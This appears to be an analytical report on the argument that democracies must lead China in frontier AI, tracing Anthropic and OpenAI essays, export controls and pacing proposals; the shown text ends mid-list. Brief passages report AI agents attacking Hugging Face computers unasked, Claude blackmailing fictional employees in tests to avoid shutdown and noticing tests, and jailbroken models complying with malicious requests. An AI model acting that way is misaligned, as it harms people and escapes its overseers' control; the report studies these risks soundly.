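# Democratic leadership over China as a justification for building frontier AI

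## The argument and the terms it uses

The democratic-lead argument is the claim that the United States and its allies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do, and that this justifies building it in the first place. American companies that call their own technology potentially catastrophic have made the argument since 2024, usually in reference to China. The two most relevant to this report are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

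Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated both the argument and its main difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He wrote that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also wrote that developers must slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. He had explained why two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that AI systems now help to build their successors and that this, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Hours after the November essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took similar positions in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that developers must keep competing on behalf of their countries,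 but that there should be limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because it may be beyond anyone's control.

A government that fears losing a race to China has a reason to hurry, but a developer has a reason not to if it fears losing control of what it builds. Someone can hold both fears without contradiction, but the fear about control casts doubt on the fear about China, because it is hard to say what a democracy gains by having the most powerful systems first if nobody can control them.

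### The companies and the basic concepts

OpenAI, which Altman leads, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off the current AI boom. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which describes itself as focused on safety and went public in November 2026. Google, Meta and xAI also build frontier models in the United States. In early 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that China now had one, DeepSeek. More Chinese companies have since joined the field. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. The internet groups Alibaba and ByteDance train large models too. The Chinese firms all operate under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, and Anthropic usually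 names the party, not the country, as the rival.

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the processing done on them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that most of the gains in AI capability have come from using more compute. The American company Nvidia designs many of the best chips, but making them also requires firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so a few friendly governments can decide who gets them.

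Export controls are the rules those governments, led by the United States, use to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Smugglers evade the rules. Chinese companies can also avoid them legally by training their models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. In late 2026 members of Congress were negotiating over three bills to tighten the controls. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the bills would track Nvidia chips sold abroad more closely, set stricter limits on chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

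Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and in July 2026 it blamed the practice for the rapidly closing gap between the two countries, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, groups other advantages of being behind under the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can copy efficiency gains that others have proven, buy similar training material more cheaply, read published research, or steal.

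Loss of control means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It differs from misuse, where a system does what a malicious person wants. Amodei was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm with equally wayward aims could have done catastrophic harm.

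Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In its full form, which does not yet exist, they would do all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, though people still chose which problems to work on. Recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control because small faults in a model's aims could compound as each model builds the next, while the people nominally in charge understand less and less of the process.

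Amodei uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic's own planned trial is 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

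The lead is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Different tests give different values for it.

### The argument as a set of premises

Put in numbered form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. It will give its holder great military and political power.
3. An authoritarian government that held it would use that power to entrench its rule and extend repression.
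4. A lead for the democracies prevents this.
5. Therefore careful companies in democracies should build it.

Premise 1 is meant to answer the simplest objection, that a company afraid of a technology could decline to make it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, is more guarded. It calls the company's existence a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. Anthropic does not treat a halt as impossible in principle. In *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On Anthropic's own account, then, powerful AI is coming regardless in a world without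 such an agreement, which is a claim about politics and much weaker than a claim about the technology.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the most vivid statement of premise 2, comparing a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The comparison is an illustration, not evidence, and three years is much longer than the "several months" by which Anthropic estimated American models were ahead in May 2026. Anthropic's more concrete example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had made such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. In that situation a lead of months would matter, at least for a while.

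Premise 3 is partly documented and partly a prediction. Security agencies in Xinjiang, in western China, already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance. The prediction is that AI will remove an old limit on tyranny, which is that rulers need many people to watch and punish others, and some of those people may refuse. This prediction seems reasonable, and it applies to any government, as Amodei grants when he proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons in the United States.

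Premise 4 is less straightforward than it looks, because a lead delays a rival but does not obviously prevent anything. In the favourable future that Anthropic's paper describes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, but China still gets similar capabilities in 2029 or 2030. The paper also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. The lead therefore gives democracies time, and the premise holds only if they use it for something that lasts, such as setting international rules or gaining the leverage to make Beijing accept them.

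The four premises, even if granted, are not quite enough to establish the conclusion. The argument also assumes that a careful company's work makes the outcome better than it would be if that company stayed out, and that the builders can keep control of what they build. Amodei states the second assumption alongside his warning about authoritarian states, saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Both companies thus accept that the argument fails if control fails, but it is unclear how they would find out in time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe building is possible nor why he expects to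 notice if it is not.

Mowshowitz also has a useful test of how much Anthropic's case for building depends on the China premise. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If yes, fear of authoritarian states keeps Anthropic building. If no, much of its motivation comes from the benefits of AI and the belief that it can be safe, and Anthropic would presumably want to build powerful AI even in a world without the CCP.

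### Three conclusions that do not stand or fall together

Politicians and company executives draw three recommendations from this argument and tend to treat them as one: that the United States should deny China chips, that it should stay ahead of China, and that a given company should build as fast as it does. These concern different actors, since governments write export controls, a lead belongs to a country, and a firm's management decides the speed of its training programme.

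A person can support the chip controls and still object to the speed of AI development, as Mowshowitz does. He supports the three bills before Congress, but he criticises Anthropic for racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example on the way there. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to Amodei's January essay, he had already agreed with Amodei about export controls but disliked the aggressively adversarial framing.

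The position is coherent because one side can preserve its lead by slowing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese laboratory would match an American model after twelve months. If tighter controls delay the Chinese laboratory by another six months, the American one can spend six extra months on safety and still be twelve months ahead. Amodei reasons the same way, according to InfoCom, which reports his view that stricter controls would help to keep the American lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully. OpenAI backs the same three bills while asking for limits on superintelligence. This approach works only as far as the controls are effective, and Anthropic's own account of smuggling and rented data centres suggests that so far they have gaps.

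Wanting the United States to stay ahead also doesn't settle how fast Anthropic or OpenAI should go. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is". Because several American companies are close together, the new front-runner would most likely be American too. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, he called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

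If every American company slowed down and the Chinese ones did not, the American lead would shrink. Anthropic warns that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. How much the lead would shrink is an empirical question. The ChinaTalk analysis finds slowing down more compatible with an American lead than many people think, partly because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

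A company needs a reason besides China to justify its own speed. Anthropic's reason is that a safety-focused laboratory at the frontier can pull the others toward better practice, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits that a company has more of this influence when it is in front, but that being in front speeds up the whole field. This argument is about the conduct of rival developers, and it would apply just as well if all of them were American.

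People who agree that America should lead can want opposite domestic policies. President Trump has cited the danger of China closing the gap as a reason for lighter rules on American developers, InfoCom notes, while Amodei wants binding rules. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A supporter of that bill could also vote for all the chip controls.

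### The main documents, July 2024 to November 2026

- 25 July 2024: Altman's op-ed in *The Washington Post*, which Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*.
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- January 2025: Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.
- January 2026: Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- 14 May 2026: Anthropic, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*.
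- 4 June 2026: Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*.
- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- July 2026: an open letter on pacing by over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which the think tank IFP describes.
- September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*.

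## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead, 2024 to 2026

Amodei first made the case at length in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about medicine and economic growth. It describes what people could gain from "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work unsupervised for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at many times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and has used the phrase ever since.

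He expected such systems to improve health and reduce poverty almost by their nature, but saw no similar tendency toward democracy or peace. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it is likely to be very good at propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats need more than elected governments do. He therefore thought people would have to work deliberately toward democracy and peace, and the entente was his best guess at how to do so.

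### The entente

A coalition of democracies would start by securing the supply chain for powerful AI and scaling up quickly, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This would give the coalition a clear advantage, which Amodei thought could be enough even if it was temporary. The coalition would use the advantage to become militarily superior, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer and giving up their competition with the democracies than fighting a stronger opponent.

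Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. India later showed the risk of such sharing when it made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing AI carries a similar risk, because a system that can design drugs may also be able to design weapons. A coalition that shares such a system widely has to trust or police everyone who receives it.

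Amodei credited the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American think tank with a long history of defence research. The paper laid out roughly the strategy he was describing. The most hopeful result he described was an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival.

The final step would require China to accept the deal as it watched its rivals become militarily superior, rather than steal or sabotage the technology, or use force while it still had the chance. Amodei acknowledged that the plan would be very difficult and would need wise decisions about how to balance threats and offers.

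Amodei deliberately wrote little in the essay about losing control of AI. He explained that he spent much of his time on the risks and wanted to describe the future that could follow if they were overcome. But the entente is a strategy for reaching that future, and it assumes that the AI systems will do what the coalition wants. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked that assumption the same month.

### Two worlds, separated by chips

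In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close, in some respects, to the performance of the best American models at a lower cost. Some commentators took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important. He told ChinaTalk that costs had been falling all along, and that DeepSeek's low costs surprised people who had only just started paying attention.

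He argued that cheaper training does not reduce companies' need for chips, because they spend the savings on better models. He expected that building an AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He said several American companies would have that many chips, but that it was unclear whether any Chinese company would.

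Amodei argued that if China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both China and the United States. He did not expect this balance to last, because even with AI systems of equal quality, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses, and its large industrial base would help it pull ahead in everything else. Without the chips, China would face a unipolar world in which only the United States and its allies had powerful AI, at least for a time. They might then keep the lead for good, because AI systems can help make better AI systems. He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

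This turned the broad strategy of 2024 into a forecast with a date and one decisive variable. The forecast has only partly held up. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that China was still behind on chip production, but that DeepSeek and Moonshot had narrowed the gap in capability. A country can apparently stay fairly close to the frontier with far fewer chips, which neither of the forecast's two scenarios allows for. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies smuggle and rent chips and copy American models. That may well be right, but it makes the controls hard to evaluate, since Anthropic can attribute Chinese successes to evasion and failures to the controls.

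The reasoning about the two worlds does not include loss of control. Amodei argues that AI that helps build its successors could make a democratic lead permanent. By September 2026, he was citing the same capability as a reason to slow down.

Anthropic took the argument about chips to the Senate in December 2025. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, testified that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap. He also told the senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to keep America's lead, although he had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. The word "controllable" matters because China has plenty of talent, data and energy, which the American government can do little about, but the government can decide where Nvidia's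 chips go.

### Why the CCP comes first, and why chips decide the pace

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, discusses five kinds of danger from AI. The case against the CCP appears in the part about using AI to seize power, where Amodei worries about four tools in particular. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. AI surveillance could read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government. AI companions that know their users well could shape their opinions over years. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise a ruler on how to use the other three.

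He then ranks the actors who might misuse these tools, taking into account their access to AI, political power and record of repression. The CCP comes first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, so he considers the United States a more serious risk than any dictatorship except China. Less democratic countries that host large data centres come third, followed by AI companies, including his own. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can also attack the body, and he would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Anthropic was soon in a dispute with the Pentagon over similar limits.

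Amodei also argues that existing defences might not be enough. Nuclear weapons might not deter a country with powerful AI, because the AI might find its opponent's submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. In his view, drones and cyberdefences would not help a country whose own AI was much weaker than its opponent's. Even a stable balance between rival blocs would leave each government free to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

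If the CCP can use powerful AI against Chinese citizens without conquering anyone, an American lead mainly protects people outside China, although Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer. He hopes that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, suggests that intelligence services could weaken them from the inside, and wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. None of these measures would obviously stop a nuclear-armed state from surveilling its own population. Amodei concedes in a footnote that disagreement over whether nuclear deterrence still works could be destabilising.

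He argues that selling chips to China now would help it at the worst possible time, because it is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales would spread American technology around the world. He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also rejects the idea that sales could make China dependent on American chips, since China is determined to build its own industry either way.

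The essay is also where Amodei first clearly explains how the lead relates to safety. He writes that building AI carefully takes time, which is in "genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead of authoritarian countries. He considers it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, because if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. But he sees a way to slow it slightly. Denying chips to autocracies, he argues, would delay them by a few years, and democracies could "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably first.

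Selling chips to China would therefore defeat any slowdown, because every month of progress the chips gave China would leave the democracies one month less in which to slow down. Amodei also doubts that export controls can preserve the democracies' lead for more than a few years, since China will eventually make its own chips.

Loss of control gets much more attention here than in the earlier documents, and it is the first danger Amodei discusses. He rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power, but he considers it a real possibility that training gives them destructive aims. In laboratory tests, Claude had blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. It had also sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. He also warns that models from different companies may fail in similar ways because their training methods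 are similar. If the leading American models shared a flaw, a lead over China would not protect against it.

### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its most detailed case for a lead, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, in May 2026 for policymakers in Washington. Like Amodei in January, Anthropic warns that AI could make repression possible without human enforcers. It adds that China exports surveillance technology, so Chinese leadership in AI could strengthen autocrats elsewhere.

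Anthropic also makes a military argument. Chinese strategists hope that "intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout the armed forces, will let them catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic thinks a lead of months matters because a government can put a new capability of this kind into the field within weeks. Better AI would also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, which would widen the lead in other military technologies.

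#### A lead as a safety measure

The paper's most important new claim is that a large lead would make AI development safer. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This answers the complaint that talk of a race with China encourages recklessness, because in Anthropic's view the danger comes from the race being close, and democracies can escape it by getting further ahead.

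Anthropic supports the claim with evidence about Chinese developers. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests AI models, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. Chinese laboratories also often release their models as open weights, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards.

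This is good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but it doesn't show that a close race makes developers careless. Chinese laboratories might have weak safeguards for reasons unrelated to how close they are to American ones. The claim also leaves out competition within the United States. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, only a few American laboratories share the frontier, and they would still have commercial reasons to hurry. A bigger lead over China would usefully remove an excuse for not regulating them, but it wouldn't widen the gaps between them.

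#### The compute figures

Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028, but does not tie this figure to a particular test. It expects the lead to come from compute, and cites a comparison of the production plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Under those plans, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. By another estimate, American developers will have about 11 times as much compute as the Chinese AI sector if the United States tightens its restrictions.

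The production figures and the 11-fold estimate measure different things. If Huawei produces 4 percent as much as Nvidia, Nvidia's lead is 25 to 1, and at 2 percent it is 50 to 1, so an 11-fold advantage looks surprisingly small. But Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, and Chinese companies do not rely only on Huawei. The 11-fold estimate is more relevant than the production figures because training a model depends on how much compute a developer can use, whatever its source. The estimate also assumes tighter controls, so it doesn't describe the advantage American companies had when the paper came out.

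Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow over time. A company with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better training methods, which get more out of each chip. As AI models do more of the research, they speed up this cycle. Critics of export controls reply that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Anthropic grants that they are innovating but argues that efficiency multiplies compute and cannot replace it. Its best evidence is that executives at leading Chinese laboratories have named the shortage of chips as a main constraint. One described the effect of getting controlled American chips as "huge, really huge". These executives have no obvious reason to make American export controls look effective, although they may prefer to blame a chip shortage for their companies being behind.

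#### What happens in each scenario

In the favourable scenario, Washington has funded enforcement against smuggling, closed off the foreign data centres and made distillation harder. Much of the world economy runs on American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead and still extending their lead. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. American and allied organisations use advanced models to repair their software, which makes Chinese hacking less effective. More countries join the American side because it has the best technology, and this gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

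In the unfavourable scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and good-enough models, particularly in poorer countries. Chinese hackers break into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and democracies have no security advantage despite having invented the technology.

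In the paper's introduction, this scenario has Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but in the detailed version they stay slightly behind. China loses nothing important by this, since it adopts AI faster and sells it more cheaply. This suggests that having the best model is not enough, so Anthropic treats domestic adoption, global distribution and political stability as separate areas of competition. But a country that competes on adoption has to put AI into its army, power grid and companies as fast as it can, and anyone worried about losing control of AI would want to be careful about those same deployments.

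It is also unclear how the competition ends. Since Anthropic sees no finish line, democracies must presumably keep their lead indefinitely, but Amodei, in his January footnote, gives the chip controls only a few years. The paper supposes that the lead would attract allies, who would strengthen it enough to outlast the controls. This could happen, but the scenario is hypothetical and Anthropic gives no evidence that it would.

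#### What the paper omits

The paper does not discuss AI escaping human control. Its safety concerns are mostly about misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also says American and Chinese experts should discuss AI risks, without specifying which ones. It describes using models to build their successors as a source of advantage. Three weeks later, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the same process could lead to humans losing control of AI.

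The favourable scenario also includes no slowdown. The democracies use their "breathing room" to set rules and norms, while American laboratories keep releasing models far more capable than the previous ones. Amodei had already written in January that a lead could allow greater care, but Anthropic's main policy paper on the lead does not propose using it that way.

### A coalition with conditions

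Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition of democracies in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He no longer uses the word "entente", but the structure is similar. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would make membership steadily more attractive and exclusion a greater disadvantage until, ideally, the whole world had joined. As a rough illustration of why this would matter militarily, Amodei writes that a country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign 10 million of them to strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to intelligence, and so on.

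He is more specific than in 2024 about what members would do for each other. They would produce cyberdefences and drones together, help each other with unemployment caused by AI, and align their rules for approving medicines so that AI-designed drugs reach patients sooner. In 2024, countries were to receive the benefits in return for supporting the coalition's strategy. He now also requires every member, including the United States, to reject AI-powered repression at home and adopt safeguards against it.

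The essay also includes loss of control in its regulatory plan. Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for this and three other risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed. He bases the plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, and wants coalition members to coordinate their rules. This would give the coalition a way to keep dangerous models off the market, which the entente of 2024 lacked. Amodei still does not propose a way to slow development as a whole. He writes that stricter measures might become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but that it is too early to design them.

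### Why Amodei came to favour slowing down

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that he thought the time had come. He gave two reasons, the start of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither reason concerns China. He was no less critical of the CCP, but he now thought American models were more dangerous than he had before.

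Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He thought nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

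This is a sensible reason to prefer a slowdown now to one in 2023, but it assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei had warned in January that new problems are especially likely to appear when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do. If the most serious faults appear only then, an earlier slowdown will be less useful than he hopes.

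#### The three steps

The plan's first step is for each frontier company to let outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work inside it with access similar to an employee's, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors in banks. The evaluators would check both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei put this step first because other companies and governments have no reason to trust a promise to slow down if they cannot check it. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for anyone else.

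In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should start working on voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time and AI is moving quickly. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each could verify that the other was complying.

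The lead matters when democracies coordinate to slow AI development, because China would not be bound by their agreement. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves. A larger lead would let them slow down more, and an agreement with China could in principle remove the limit.

#### What the September essay asks for on China

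Amodei called for slowing down but also demanded tougher measures against China. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation. NDTV quotes him as urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that echoes the Biden administration.

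*Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him predicting that these measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, which he considers the period when AI matters most geopolitically. That is at least as long as the "few years" he had thought chip controls could gain, so he was relying on them for nearly all the time they could provide.

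Some readers found the combination contradictory. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Sputnik also quotes, objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold China back. Anthropic had already argued in May that talks with China are most promising while the United States has a large advantage. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to *The Straits Times*, Falcucci notes that the essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. That example supports Anthropic's argument less than it might seem to, because the talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up with the United States in long-range missiles.

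The American critic Bauschard (2026) accepts in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the "grave danger" more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in the best model would lead to military domination, and why Amodei gives so little weight to manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. The 2028 paper partly addresses these questions by covering adoption and hacking as well as model quality. But its figure of 12 to 24 months is a target that Anthropic thinks policymakers could reach, and it does not establish how large a lead the United States would need to be safe.

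#### Slowing without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also restated the plan's final step, which is for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so he does not offer Beijing access to chips in exchange for an agreement.

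He still rejected a pause, because of AI's benefits as well as the fear of authoritarian states. His belief that people can build AI safely rests on a view he says he has held since before Anthropic existed. He thinks the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed. On this view, extra time is valuable if it improves the work, but stopping the work altogether gives up the benefits for little gain in safety.

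The China argument also applies differently to a slowdown and a pause. If democracies are ahead by a certain number of months, they can delay for less time than that and still be first. A pause with no end date will eventually erase any lead unless China pauses too. Mowshowitz reports that the November essay makes roughly this argument. Amodei holds that there are other ways to restrain China, that fear of China has to be weighed against the need for safety, and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes.

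### From a source of strength to a margin for caution

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to have a lead so that they could secure the peace and share the benefits of AI on their own terms. He still does, but since January 2026, and much more since September, he has also argued that a lead would make it possible to slow down without falling behind. This makes his position more coherent. When the argument was only about strength, fear of China gave Anthropic a reason to speed up, while fear of losing control of AI gave it a reason to slow down. Now someone who wants to slow down for safety also has a reason to want the lead.

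Anthropic wants the lead to deter attacks, attract allies, give Washington leverage over Beijing, and buy time for safety research, but time that American companies spend on safety research can reduce the lead left for the other purposes. In May 2026 Anthropic said American models were at least several months ahead and hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese laboratories kept advancing at their own pace, a delay that long could use up the entire lead Anthropic hoped for, and it would far exceed a lead of several months.

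Amodei's plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, either because of tighter controls or by agreement. When he published his November essay, Congress was still negotiating the three chip bills, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents but not to limit development. A lead of several months would leave room for the short delays that Anthropic had accepted by then, but not for the year or two that Amodei hoped for, unless the controls worked much better than they had so far or Beijing also chose to slow down.

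## OpenAI's democratic and authoritarian AI, and how other developers argue

Three months before Amodei described the entente, Altman made a similar case for OpenAI in "Who will control the future of AI?", an op-ed published in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it. In the other, countries or movements that do not share their values use AI to strengthen and expand their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote, as Ma reported. He thought the United States was ahead but that its lead was insecure, and cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030.

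Altman predicted that authoritarian leaders would keep a close hold on the scientific, medical and educational benefits of AI to stay in power, as quoted in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He also predicted in the quoted text that, if they took the lead, they would force American and other companies to share user data, and use AI to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons against other countries.

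The first prediction began to look doubtful six months later, when DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. OpenAI then began to worry that China would give its AI away too freely. On the second prediction, Altman does not explain how a lead in AI would let Beijing force an American company to hand over data. Beijing might be able to if the company relied on Chinese models, but that would depend as much on whose models companies use as on whose are best.

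### The four requests

Altman asked the American government and industry for four things.

- Security: better defences for data centres, so that hackers cannot steal training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- Infrastructure: many more data centres and power plants. Altman compared them to the fibre-optic cables that had kept the United States at the centre of the internet.
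- Commercial diplomacy: clear rules on exports and foreign investment, including which chips, data and code can go into data centres abroad.
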